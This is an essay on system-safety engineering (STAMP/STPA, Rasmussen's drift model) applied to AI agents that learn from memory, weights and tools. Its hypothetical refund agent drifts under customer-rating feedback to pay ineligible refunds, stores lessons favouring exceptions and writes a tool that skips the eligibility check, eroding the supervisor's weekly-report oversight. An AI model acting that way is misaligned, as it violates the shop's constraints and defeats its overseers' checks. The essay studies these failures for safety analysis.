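# AI controllers that keep learning and the drift toward the boundary of safe operation

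## Controllers, safety constraints and AI agents that learn

System safety engineering tries to prevent accidents in complex systems such as aircraft, chemical plants and spacecraft. One of its main schools treats safety as a problem of control. A person, an organization or a computer program issues commands to a hazardous process and monitors the results, and accidents happen when those commands no longer keep the process within safe limits. AI agents now issue such commands too. An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools over many steps toward a goal, and some agents change their own behavior as they work, for instance by storing lessons from past tasks. Such agents can drift, meaning that their behavior moves gradually, under steady pressure, toward the boundary of safe operation, beyond which people may lose control of the process. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen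 described this movement in human organizations in 1997.

### The control loop

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the best-known version of the control view in 2004. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, she argued that older models, which explained a loss as a chain of failures, miss accidents in which nothing fails. She retold the case of an accident at a chemical reactor in England where every component, including the software, met its specification. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The plant's designers had told the programmers that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every setting as it was. When a signal indicated that a gearbox was low on oil, the computer did so. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the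 cooling water had only begun to increase, so the water stayed at a low rate. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

Leveson called the new model STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, accidents result from inadequate enforcement of constraints on how a system behaves. The basic unit of analysis is the feedback loop, in which a controller sends commands to a controlled process and receives feedback about it. Leveson and Thomas (2018) wrote a handbook for STPA, the hazard analysis method that grew out of STAMP. In the handbook, a controller contains a control algorithm and a process model. The control algorithm is the rule for turning information into commands. The process model is the controller's representation of the process, which feedback keeps up to date. A thermostat's process model may be a single number,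 the room temperature. In a human controller, the process model is a mental model, and the control algorithm is the procedures or habits by which the person decides.

The crash of the Mars Polar Lander, which Thomas (2024) analyzes in *STPA Introduction*, shows why engineers distinguish the process model from the control algorithm. As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded, the footpad sensors picked up the vibration, and a touchdown signal reached the computer. The process model then showed the craft as landed while it was still some 40 meters up. The control algorithm shut down the descent engines, as it should after a landing, and the lander hit the surface at about 80 km/h. The error was in the process model, whereas at the English reactor the control algorithm itself was at fault, since freezing every setting was dangerous just after catalyst had been added.

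A controller is supposed to revise its process model all the time. Learning that changes the control algorithm is more serious, because safety engineers examined that algorithm when they judged the system acceptable.

### Safety constraints and the structure that enforces them

A safety constraint is a limit on behavior that must hold to avoid losses. Leveson and Thomas derive constraints by inverting hazards. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions outside the system, such as two aircraft flying closer together than the minimum separation. The corresponding constraint is that aircraft must keep that separation. A further constraint requires someone or something to detect any violation and prevent a collision. At the reactor, the missing constraint was that water must flow to the condenser whenever catalyst flows to the reactor, so the software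 must open the water valve first.

A single control loop is rarely enough. In aviation, air traffic controllers instruct the flight crew, the crew command the aircraft's automation, and the automation moves the physical parts of the aircraft. Commands pass down through these levels and feedback passes up. The crew and the automation are each a controller of the level below and a controlled process for the level above. Airlines, regulators and legislatures form higher levels. The whole arrangement is called the safety control structure, and each level in it imposes constraints on the level beneath. Leveson and Thomas warn that a downward arrow in a diagram of this structure means that a channel for commands exists, not that the commands are obeyed. Engineers still have to ask what happens when a command goes astray or the recipient ignores it.

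A person who supervises automation needs a model of the physical process and a model of the automation. Leveson illustrates this with the crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot wanted a radio beacon called Rozo and typed "R", its identifier on the approach chart. In the flight computer's database, "R" stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned toward mountains. One of several explanations Leveson lists is that the pilots did not understand how the computer labeled its waypoints. That computer at least followed the same rules every day, so better training could have corrected the misunderstanding.

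In this view, safety is a property of the whole system. An engineer can measure the reliability of a single valve, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it, and a valve that is safe in one plant may be dangerous in another. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) therefore defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints, whereas traditional methods multiply the probability of failures by their severity. Similarly, good scores on a safety test describe a language model on its own, but they don't show what will happen once it has tools, users and a supervisor with many other tasks.

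### An AI agent in the controller's place

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, drew a control structure for a coding agent inside a company that develops AI. The company's codebase is at the bottom, and the agent controls it by making changes. Software engineers control the agent, and a safety and security team oversees both. Like the automation in an aircraft, the agent is both a controller and a controlled process. They reconstructed the structure from public documents, so it describes a plausible company rather than a particular one.

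*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler case, in which a customer-service agent learns to associate refunds with good ratings. Suppose an online shop puts such an agent in its support chat.

The agent is the controller. The process it controls is refund payment, and its commands are to issue a refund, decline one or pass the case to a human. Its process model is the information it has gathered about the order: what the customer bought, when the parcel arrived and whether the goods came back. The safety constraint is that refunds go only to eligible customers, for example those whose goods arrived broken or who returned them within thirty days. A refund to anyone else is an unsafe control action, the STPA term for a command that leads to a hazard in its context. A support supervisor oversees the agent, writes the refund policy and reads a weekly report.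 The shop's management oversees the supervisor.

This agent gets two kinds of feedback. Order records and the customer's messages update its process model. After the chat, the customer leaves a rating of one to five stars, and the agent learns from the ratings. The ratings measure how pleased the customer is. A customer who gets a refund against the rules is usually very pleased, while an honest refusal may earn one star. The ratings therefore carry almost no information about whether the agent kept to its constraint, and they may well reward violations.

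### Four places where the agent's behavior can change

In ordinary control software, an engineer can point to the code for the control algorithm and the variables that hold the process model. In an agent, neither is as easy to locate. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's policy, the mapping from what it observes to what it does, as a function of both the underlying model and the text in its context. The agent's tools determine which actions it can take. A change to the model, the text or the tools can therefore change the commands the agent issues.

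Shao and colleagues write the learning step as a formula:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

θ stands for everything in the agent that can change, τ for the record of what it did on a task, r for the feedback it received, and θ′ for the agent afterward. The function f is the update rule. In the shop, τ might be a chat that ended in a refund, and r might be a five-star rating. Gao and colleagues use nearly the same formula and add the designer's aim, which is to choose f to maximize the agent's total performance over a sequence of tasks. That aim includes no separate safety constraint. Eligibility counts only if the shop's engineers include it in the performance measure or enforce it from outside.

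Shao and colleagues divide θ into model, memory, tools and workflow, and *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) uses the same four parts. For questions of control, it works better to treat the current context as a separate part and to combine tools and workflow. Gao and colleagues include only persistent updates in their definition of a self-evolving agent, which is reasonable for a survey of learning methods. A safety engineer also has to consider temporary effects, because a refund that the agent wrongly pays out in one chat is gone even if the agent behaves perfectly in the next.

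The current context is the text available to the model as it works: the shop's instructions, the conversation so far, and the results its tools return. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once. Text in the context can change the model's behavior considerably without changing the model itself, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a customer who pastes in three earlier chats that all ended in refunds may make a fourth refund more likely.

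Stored experience remains available after the chat ends. The agent writes lessons or records into an experience memory, and software later retrieves the relevant ones and adds them to the context of a new task. In Mem0, a system that Gao and colleagues describe, the agent extracts the important facts from recent dialogue, then adds them to memory, merges them with older entries or deletes entries they contradict. Another system, ExpeL, distills past attempts into general rules. The shop's agent might note after a five-star chat that customers appreciate a quick refund, and have that note in its context again a week later.

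Weights are the numbers inside a neural network, often many billions, that determine how it turns input into output. Training adjusts them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, such as the shop's best-rated chats. Continual learning, also called lifelong learning, means training on a stream of new tasks while trying to keep old abilities, which networks tend to lose as they acquire new ones. Engineers usually run this training, but some systems train themselves. In the Self-Challenging Agent, another of the survey's examples, a model sets itself problems, tries to solve them, and trains on the successful attempts. Weights can also change all at once when a company swaps in a newer model. Carlucci and colleagues point out that the monitoring around the agent then remains calibrated to the old model.

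Tools and workflow are the software around the model. Tools are functions the model can call, such as looking up an order or paying a refund. The workflow sets the order of steps, such as requiring an eligibility check before any payment. Agents can write or download new tools, and they can search automatically for workflows that score better. The shop's agent might write a tool that pays the refund and sends an apology in one call, without an eligibility check.

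| Place of change | How fast it changes | Who makes the change | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | With every message | The customer, the shop, the tools and the agent's own output | A transcript, if the shop keeps one |
| Stored experience | After a task, with effect from the next | Usually the agent | Readable entries, though edits can erase earlier versions |
| Weights | Hours to weeks of training, then a single switch | Engineers or the model's supplier; in self-training, the agent | A saved version that people can restore but cannot read |
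| Tools and workflow | From minutes to the pace of software releases | Engineers, outside suppliers or the agent | Code, with a history if someone keeps it |

A record does not always help a supervisor much. Engineers can know exactly when the weights changed, and can restore the old ones, but still not know which customers will now get a different answer. Memory entries are in plain language, but there may be thousands of them, and each one's effect depends on when the software retrieves it. Shao and colleagues recommend that operators keep a tamper-proof log of every self-modification, save versions of the agent, and test that they can return to a safe one.

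Who starts a change matters as much as the record of it. When engineers schedule an update, their company can require tests and a signature first. An agent that rewrites its memory after every chat may change hundreds of times a day, without any such checks unless someone builds them in. Leveson observes that accidents usually follow some change in the system or its surroundings, and that companies often skip or weaken their own procedures for reviewing planned changes.

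Existing methods have only begun to cover controllers that keep learning. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) note in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that traditional hazard analysis has worked best on systems that do not learn or adapt. Their framework treats a human as the controller, and they leave automated AI controllers and systems that modify their own training or architecture to later work. The shop's supervisor may have approved the refund agent in March after watching it handle fifty cases correctly. By June, its memory has filled up and its supplier has replaced the model, but the refund policy has not changed. How can a control structure designed for one control algorithm constrain a controller whose algorithm keeps changing?

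## How work drifts toward the boundary of safe operation

People also change how they work after their procedures are approved, so safety researchers had to think about changing controllers long before AI agents existed. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Jens Rasmussen (1997) reviewed court reports on several disasters, including the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl reactor explosion and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. He argued that the organizations had been migrating toward an accident for some time under pressure to be cost-effective, and that coincidences of independent failures and human errors did not explain the disasters.

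### The space of possible work

Every job leaves the worker some freedom. A written procedure fixes some steps, but people still choose how and when to carry them out. Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, explained that better instructions cannot remove this freedom because whoever writes an instruction usually considers one task, while the worker has several under way at once. As a result, people practically never follow rules to the letter, even in nuclear power plants. Civil servants can even strike by doing exactly what the rules require.

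Rasmussen drew the possible ways of doing a job as an area with three boundaries. Work past the boundary of economic failure costs more than the organization can afford, and work past the boundary of unacceptable workload takes more effort than people can or will give. The third boundary, functionally acceptable performance, is the boundary of safe operation.

Steady pressures, which Rasmussen called gradients, act on the work inside this area. Management normally supplies a cost gradient by favoring whatever is cheaper. Workers find an effort gradient as they learn which methods are easier. *Going Solid*, a later paper that applies the model to patient safety, calls the current state of the work its operating point. The cost gradient pushes this point away from economic failure and the effort gradient pushes it away from excessive workload, so both push it toward the safety boundary.

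The operating point moves irregularly because conditions vary from day to day and people try out small changes. Rasmussen compared these variations to the "Brownian movements" of molecules in a gas. The gradients affect which variations last. If a nurse or a mechanic tries a shortcut that saves ten minutes and nothing bad happens, the shortcut is likely to remain in use.

Nobody knows exactly where the safety boundary is, so organizations work within a perceived boundary, which they try to keep well inside the real one. The space between the two is the error margin.

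### Why defense in depth hides the movement

Designers of hazardous systems usually add several defenses, so that one mistake cannot cause a disaster. Rasmussen thought this strategy, known as defense in depth, makes drift harder to notice, because breaching one defense has no visible effect if the others hold.

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open, took in water and capsized, killing 193 people. Rasmussen's diagram of the causes has two main branches. One leads to impaired stability. A shipyard had installed equipment that added weight, truck companies' routines produced excess loads, and too many passengers came aboard. The other branch leads to the docking procedure. The company had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth required a different procedure. Managers were pressing for time, and the crew had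 settled into unsafe rules of thumb.

The people who made these decisions worked in different departments and companies at different times, each trying to make one part of the operation cheaper or quicker. A somewhat overloaded ferry still reaches port if its doors are shut. Whether the extra weight was safe depended on what other people did about the doors, which the people loading the ship could not see. Rasmussen concluded that the boundary for one person depends on which defenses others have already breached. He also thought that if an extra safety measure had prevented the final mistake, another mistake would very likely have triggered the accident later.

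Staff can stop using a defense and notice no difference, even though the risk of an accident has risen sharply. Suppose a job has three independent defenses, each of which fails one time in a hundred, and an accident happens only when every defense in use fails. With all three in use, that is once in a million jobs, or once in a thousand years at a thousand jobs a year. If the staff stop using one defense, the risk rises a hundredfold, to one accident in ten years, yet in about nine years out of ten they will see no difference. If they drop another, they can expect ten accidents a year. Real defenses are less independent than this, since the same pressure to save money acts on all of them.

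Brooker (2014), in a blog post about running software services, used Rasmussen's diagram to argue that defense in depth turns the safety boundary into a gradient, so safety can deteriorate a long way before any accident. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes how this might happen with automated aircraft. To get more traffic through a large runway in clear weather, operators might leave an aircraft's perception software engaged for longer, or accept larger deviations from its intended track. Either change would violate the safety case, the written argument that justified deployment. But traffic would move faster without an accident, and people would stop seeing it as a violation.

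### Drift into failure

In *Why we need new accident models*, the human-factors researcher Sidney Dekker called such movement "drift into failure". His main case is Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after a mechanism in its tail broke. The mechanism set the angle of the horizontal tail with a nut that traveled along a long screw, called a jackscrew. The nut's thread wore away because it didn't have enough grease.

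When the first aircraft of this family entered service in the 1960s, the manufacturer recommended greasing the screw every 300 to 350 flight hours. By 1985 the interval had reached 700 hours, and it rose to 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. In 1996 a new schedule set the interval at eight months with no limit on hours, which for Alaska Airlines meant about 2,550 hours. The time between checks for wear also grew, from a recommended 3,600 hours to about 9,550. According to Dekker, nobody broke a rule, and the regulator agreed to the changes in the wear checks.

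Dekker attributes drift partly to an imbalance in feedback. An airline can immediately measure how much time and money it saves by greasing a screw less often, but it cannot easily measure how much safety it loses. A safe landing may be weak evidence that the longer interval is safe, because many other things also affect whether the screw holds. Still, each uneventful flight seems to confirm that the interval is fine, so it becomes the norm and the starting point for the next extension. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a similar process the normalization of deviance.

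### Rasmussen's three remedies

Rasmussen expected people to use up most of any safety margin added between normal work and the boundary. Anti-lock brakes let drivers keep control when braking hard, but research he cited found that drivers adapted in ways that offset the benefit. Studies of separate bicycle paths had found something similar. Some traffic psychologists explained such results as "risk homeostasis", the idea that people adjust their behavior to keep perceived risk constant. Rasmussen preferred the simpler explanation that people respond to how the vehicle handles and continue to work close to the point where they would lose control. A wider margin can make matters worse if the new design leaves less room to recover or makes the loss of control more abrupt.

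Safety campaigns create a counter-gradient, a pressure away from the boundary. Rasmussen accepted that campaigns can maintain the margin, but only while they continue. The pressure to reduce cost and effort never stops, so the struggle for a good safety culture "will never end". He also doubted that campaigns could make industries that were already very safe much safer.

He thought the most promising approach was to identify the boundaries explicitly, make them visible to the people doing the work, and let those people practice coping near them. This might also make the work more efficient. Operating close to a known boundary may be safer than relying on a large margin that people will erode unpredictably.

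This remedy depends on finding the boundary. Engineers can calculate many of the conditions for safe operation of a chemical or nuclear plant with well-understood physics, but Rasmussen said that finding the boundary for less structured work was still a research problem. He also wrote that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel," and he and Svedung later called for risk management that compares the measured level of safety with an explicit target.

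### Drift as a random walk

Rasmussen did not put his model into equations, but a random walk with drift can illustrate it. Suppose work starts 100 units from the boundary. Cost and effort move it 0.5 units closer each week on average, and random variation with a standard deviation of 5 units comes on top. For continuous movement, with margin M, drift d and weekly noise σ, the time until the work first reaches the boundary has

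mean = M / d

standard deviation = σ √(M / d³)

The mean time to cross the boundary is 200 weeks, with a standard deviation of about 141 weeks. A workplace under these pressures might therefore cross it in its second year or its eighth.

The drift is also hard to see. In one week, the noise is ten times as large as the drift. After 100 weeks, the drift has moved the work by 50 units, only as far as the noise typically moves it in that time. The drift takes 400 weeks to reach twice the noise, and by then most such workplaces have already crossed the boundary.

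A safety campaign that pushes back by 0.4 units a week leaves a net drift of 0.1 units a week toward the boundary. This raises the mean time before the work crosses the boundary to 1,000 weeks, but the work still crosses it eventually.

| Counter-gradient per week | Net drift toward the boundary | Mean time to the boundary | Crossed within 200 weeks | Ever cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 200 weeks | 63% | All |
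| 0.4 | 0.1 | 1,000 weeks | 23% | All |
| 0.5 | 0 | No finite mean | 16% | All |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | No finite mean | 10% | 45% |

Even when the safety campaign exactly cancels the drift, random variation eventually carries every workplace across the boundary, although some take an extremely long time. A workplace has a chance of never crossing only if the campaign is stronger than the cost and effort gradients.

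The example also suggests why Rasmussen preferred visible boundaries. A safety campaign pushes back equally hard wherever the work is, but people who can see the boundary can push back hardest when they are close to it. They also do not need to detect the drift, because they can see how far they are from the boundary. Doubling the margin to 200 units doubles the mean time to reach the boundary, to 400 weeks, unless people use up the extra space.

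In this random walk the boundary stays still and the pressure never changes. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a richer system-dynamics simulation, in which quantities accumulate and feed back on one another. Pressure for better performance also makes the boundary of acceptable performance drift. (Presumably this is the boundary that people perceive, since pressure for output cannot change what a ship or a reactor can withstand.) The simulated organization can end up "flirting with the margin", at very high risk of a catastrophic failure. In a variety of scenarios, the simulation reproduced the behavior Rasmussen had described, so the forces he named are enough to produce it. But the modelers built those forces into the simulation, and we cannot infer from the result how often real organizations drift.

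### Can anyone see drift before the accident?

One objection is that drift is only a story people tell after an accident. Investigators work backward from the accident and nearly always find a series of slightly relaxed rules. They rarely study companies that relaxed similar rules and had no accident. Some of those changes were probably sensible, because the original rules had been too cautious.

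Dekker concedes much of this. He wrote that only hindsight or impossibly complete oversight can connect such decisions to the actual risk. He also doubted that reports of minor incidents would help. Alaska's mechanics often had to grease the screw at night, from the basket of a lift truck, through openings barely large enough for one hand. They always did the job this way, so they did not report it.

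*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) restates Rasmussen's view that migration toward higher risk is predictable rather than random, and adds Leveson's lesson that organizations can detect it through leading indicators, measurements that change before an accident happens. This seems right about the direction but too optimistic about the timing. In 1985, someone who knew the pressures on the airline could have guessed that the next change would lengthen the greasing interval, but not how many hours would be too many. The play between the screw and the nut was a possible leading indicator, but nobody required mechanics to keep a record of it. At the accident aircraft's last check, in 1997, the play was exactly at the permitted limit. The airline measured again, got a more favorable reading and returned the aircraft to service. Readings often varied widely, so a record might have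 shown only an unclear trend.

A fair test would measure drift before anyone knows the outcome. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, points out that Rasmussen's original diagram specifies no variables, units or measurable boundaries, and proposes some for software. The paper's example is a program that retries failed requests. Retries can rescue a request, but they add load to the system, so engineers limit them. In each of two test runs, 20 of 120 attempts were retries, well below a limit of 50%. The share had just fallen to that level in one run and just risen to it in the other, so the reading alone did not show which way the share was moving.

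Krasnovsky then lowered the limit to 20% for the run in which retries were rising. On the study's scale, the distance to the nearest limit fell from 1.394 to 0.193, although the software's behavior had not changed. A record of drift therefore has to separate changes in behavior from changes in the rules. The limits in these runs were administrative, and Krasnovsky has not yet established that crossing them leads to service failures, or that the projected paths work as forecasts. So the claim that drift is predictable still rests mainly on reasoning about gradients and on past accidents.

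### Which controllers can drift

Rasmussen was describing how people find their way through their work, although his diagram looks like a point moving through a space of system states, as Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) observes. The mechanism requires four conditions but does not require a person. Rasmussen did not list these conditions, but they follow from the parts of his model.

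A controller can drift toward the boundary only if it has freedom of action, meaning more than one way to do its job. A thermostat with a fixed rule has no such freedom. Drift also requires a gradient, a steady pressure that makes some ways of doing the job more attractive than others. Without a gradient, the controller's behavior may cross the boundary by chance, but it has no tendency to move toward it.

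Drift requires that the controller receive local feedback on its performance soon enough to learn which variations helped. A mechanic, for example, notices a saved hour the same day. The feedback must also not show where the boundary is. If each step toward danger produced a clear and immediate warning, the controller could learn to turn back. It would also have to be inclined to do so, which is why Rasmussen treated commitment to safety separately from knowledge of the limits.

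The online shop's refund agent can meet all four conditions. It has more than one way to settle a case, and customers rate chats higher when they get a refund, whether or not they were eligible. The agent does not get tired, so there may be no gradient toward less effort, but the ratings can take its place. The ratings can cause drift only if the agent's update rule uses them.

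## What STAMP says about control algorithms that change

If the refund agent's update rule uses the ratings, its control algorithm in June will differ from the one the supervisor approved in March. STAMP as a theory can accommodate such a controller, despite the common objection that it assumes a fixed control algorithm that engineers designed in advance. Much of the practice does make that assumption.

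### Change in theory and in practice

In her 2004 paper, Leveson described a system as a process that continually adapts to reach its goals and to respond to changes in itself and its surroundings, rather than a "static design". An investigator who uses STAMP therefore asks why the existing controls did not prevent or detect maladaptive changes, meaning changes that lead a system to violate its safety constraints. One of her examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after hot gas escaped from a joint in a booster rocket. Engineers had adopted a new putty and new leak checks for these joints while the shuttle was in service, but nobody had adequately verified that the joints still met their safety constraints.

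In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson wrote that managers may have to limit the types of change that occur, but should otherwise allow as much flexibility and improvement as the safety constraints permit. She and her colleagues also accounted for change in their accident analyses. After *E. coli* contaminated the water supply of Walkerton, Canada, they modeled the controls that should have kept the water safe, then made a second model of how those controls had changed and decayed over time.

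Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, reviewed 31 papers that used STAMP or STPA on systems with learned components, most often self-driving vehicles. In 29 of them, the analysts modeled only the system in operation. In the other two, they also modeled its development. None modeled the inside of a learned component, so a whole neural network was one box in the diagram. An analyst who never revisits that box is treating the algorithm as fixed, although STAMP does not require this.

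### How an algorithm becomes unsafe

Leveson lists four ways in which a control algorithm can fail to enforce safety constraints. Engineers may design it badly, as at the English reactor. The process may change and make a safe algorithm unsafe. If the algorithm is automated, maintainers may modify it badly. If people carry it out, it may change through "natural adaptation", because feedback and experimentation, as well as training and written procedures, affect how people do a job. Rasmussen's gradients act through this kind of adaptation.

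A learning agent is automated, but it adapts through feedback and experimentation, as people do, and can change without a maintainer modifying it. For example, no engineer edits anything when the refund agent stores a lesson about quick refunds. Leveson's list does not include automated controllers that change in this way.

The gap is easy to close in theory, because the book's diagram of control flaws includes "incorrect modification or adaptation" in its label for the control algorithm and doesn't specify who or what adapts. The gap matters more in practice, because companies guard against bad maintenance and human adaptation in different ways. They can review a maintainer's modification before release, but people adapt unannounced, so companies rely on audits and retraining to catch the changes. Human habits usually spread slowly, so if one refund clerk becomes too generous, the damage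 is mostly limited to that clerk's cases. An AI agent can also change unannounced, but one note in its memory can affect every later chat that retrieves it, so the change can spread as widely as a software release.

STAMP already covers the case one level up, where the supervisor controls the agent. When the agent learns, the process the supervisor controls changes. Suppose the supervisor's control algorithm is to read the weekly report and investigate any unusually large refund. If the agent begins to approve many small refunds that break the rules, that routine can become unsafe even though the supervisor follows it exactly as before.

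Leveson warns that accidents can result when a control algorithm does not account for the delay between a change in the process and feedback about it. When feedback is slow, the controller may have to predict what the process will need. For example, a supervisor who gets a weekly report would have to predict the behavior of an agent that rewrites its memory throughout the week.

### Asynchronous evolution

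Many accidents happen after one part of a system is changed without the necessary changes to other parts. The psychologist Jacques Leplat called this asynchronous evolution, and Leveson adopted the term. Her main example is the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in 1996. The rocket flew a different trajectory from its predecessor, Ariane 4, but engineers had not changed the software of the inertial reference system, which tracks a rocket's motion. The new trajectory violated one of the software's assumptions, and the system sent an error message that the attitude control software treated as flight data. The onboard computer then issued an unsafe command to the nozzles of the boosters and the main engine, and the rocket was lost shortly after launch, even though each component had operated exactly as its designers had planned.

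In the Ariane accident, unchanged software failed on a new trajectory. A learning agent's software changes while the people and rules around it stay the same, so the loss of contact with the solar observatory SOHO in 1998 is a closer parallel. It happened partly because nobody told the operators about a functional change in a procedure for spinning down the spacecraft's gyroscopes. The shop's supervisor is in the same position after the supplier replaces the model without notice.

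A hazard analysis can also go out of date when the equipment hasn't changed. Engineers who analyzed early implanted pacemakers assumed that the patients would be adults who would lie quietly in the doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. Doctors later began to use pacemakers in children, and the analysis no longer held. Leveson concluded that people can update control algorithms effectively only if they can find a record of the assumptions behind the original analysis and every later one. Someone must also check those assumptions during operation.

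Even a good record does not ensure that anyone tests the part that changes. A Titan rocket with a Centaur upper stage failed to deliver a Milstar satellite because of a typing error on a load tape, which held data for the attitude control software. In Leveson's terms, the tape was essentially part of the software's process model. Each group thought another group was testing the software with the actual tape, but nobody was. An agent's memory can go untested in a similar way. The supplier may test the model and the shop's engineers may test the workflow, both with an empty memory, while nobody tests the agent with the memory it has built up by June.

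### Which results of STPA go out of date

A change in the control algorithm affects the results of STPA's four steps differently. In the first step, analysts define the losses, hazards and safety constraints. The refund shop could lose money by paying refunds it does not owe, and customers could lose money by not receiving refunds they are owed. The hazards are that the shop approves a refund for an ineligible customer or refuses one to an eligible customer. Analysts would add two constraints to the one that refunds go only to eligible customers. Eligible customers must receive their refunds, and a person or system must detect any wrongful approval in time to stop or recover the payment.

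These statements do not depend on how the agent reaches its decisions, so they hold whatever it learns. The shop would have to revise them if it changed its refund policy or gave the agent new powers. For instance, an agent that could edit delivery addresses could send someone's order to a thief.

The second step is to model the control structure as a diagram of management, the supervisor, the agent, the payment system, and the commands and feedback between them. New weights or memories don't change this diagram, but a new tool adds a command to it. The diagram also needs a loop that ordinary software lacks, in which the update rule uses customers' ratings to change the agent.

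In the third step, analysts take each command and ask when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, mistime it or sustain it for the wrong length of time. The agent should not withhold a refund when the goods arrived broken, or pay one to a customer who simply kept the goods. It should not pay for a return before the parcel is back. Duration does not apply here, because a refund is a single payment and not a continuous command. An unsafe control action combines a command with a context, so this list also remains valid when the algorithm changes, although learning may change how often the agent takes each unsafe action.

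In the fourth step of STPA, the hazard analysis method based on STAMP, analysts identify loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur. These scenarios depend on assumptions about the controller that may later become false.

| Loss scenario | Assumption about the agent | Change that breaks the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads a delivery date and pays for a late return | The model reads dates correctly, as it did in fifty test cases | The supplier replaces the model |
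| A customer talks the agent into an exception | The agent knows of no exceptions beyond the written policy | The agent stores a lesson that exceptions earn good ratings |
| The agent pays before the eligibility check has finished | The workflow always runs the check first | The agent writes a tool that pays without the check |
| The supervisor overlooks a wrongful refund in the weekly report | Wrongful refunds are rare enough to stand out | Wrongful refunds become so common that they look normal |

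Thomas includes flawed assumptions among the causes of hazards that STPA can help anticipate. An analyst who finds a flawed assumption about ordinary software can correct it and move on, but an assumption about a learning agent may be correct during the analysis and false three months later. The agent may also develop a behavior that nobody thought to include in the scenarios.

An analyst can avoid part of this problem by assuming that the agent might issue any command its tools allow. This fits STPA, which already considers worst cases. The safety requirements then apply to things outside the agent, such as payment software that blocks a refund unless the warehouse has logged the parcel within thirty days. Such a requirement remains useful however much the agent learns. But some conditions are harder for software to check. Judging whether a vase arrived broken may depend on a photograph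 and the customer's account, and the shop uses an agent partly to make that judgment. Someone would have to revisit the scenarios about that judgment whenever the agent changes significantly.

### Extensions for learning before deployment

Several groups have adapted STPA to controllers that learn or adapt. Two of their methods mainly address learning during development.

Qi and colleagues argue that the causes of a machine-learning failure may lie in the data, the training process or the network's architecture, and that an analyst who studies only the system's operation will miss them. Their method, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, so the hazard analysis covers the developers' decisions. For a controller that learns by trial and error, these include the choice of simulated scenarios and of the reward function, which scores the controller's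 behavior. DeepSTPA also represents the network's layers separately so that analysts can trace a hazard to a particular stage of its processing.

Their published test case is an automatic emergency braking system in which a neural network decides when to brake. They compared their analysis with an earlier STPA study of emergency braking, whose control structure had only sensors, a controller and actuators. They focused on the control structures, reasoning that analysts who model more control actions may also identify more unsafe ones. That is plausible, although a longer list of hazards is not necessarily better.

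DeepSTPA can address some change after deployment, because Qi and colleagues describe development as a spiral in which operational data may help train the next model. But the loops it adds describe developers' work, so they suit a company that retrains its model every few months better than an agent that rewrites its memory after every chat.

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to maximize a reward. Ordinary STPA requires analysts to examine individual commands in context, which is difficult when one neural network turns sensor readings directly into movements. In RL-STPA, analysts therefore divide a mission into subtasks and test the trained controller on each one, adding disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and delays. The failures reveal unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. Engineers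 then restrict where the controller may operate, or change its reward and training, and repeat the cycle until the controller meets the safety requirements.

They demonstrated this on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. Its mission had three subtasks: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. After 20 million training steps, the drone got past a single tree in all 20 flights in still air. With a cluster of three trees, its success rate fell to 90%. Wind had a larger effect:

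| Wind speed | Success rate in obstacle avoidance |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The researchers concluded from the flights at 9 m/s that the drone often steered too weakly or too strongly. They judged it safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s, around obstacles like those in its training.

This judgment seems generous. If the 95% also comes from 20 flights, one flight failed, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 25%. The drone also came closer to the tree than the permitted 0.25 meters in still air. It did not crash, but it violated a safety constraint from the analysis.

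Senczyszyn and colleagues then planned to train the drone further in wind, with 3 million steps at each level, and to penalize it for flying too close to obstacles. They have not yet reported how the retrained drone performs. Their cycle ends when they judge the controller ready to deploy, and they leave adjusting the safety bounds during operation to future work. The limit of 4.5 m/s therefore applies to one set of weights, and engineers would have to measure it again after any further training.

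### Extensions for change during operation

*A Comparison of Hazards and Efficiencies of Conventional and Adaptive Control Algorithms* (2019) applies ordinary STPA to an engineered adaptive controller, which changes while it is running. The test case is a pipe that carries oil and gas up from a pipeline. The flow can become unstable and arrive in surges (slug flow), and the pipe behaves very differently as conditions change.

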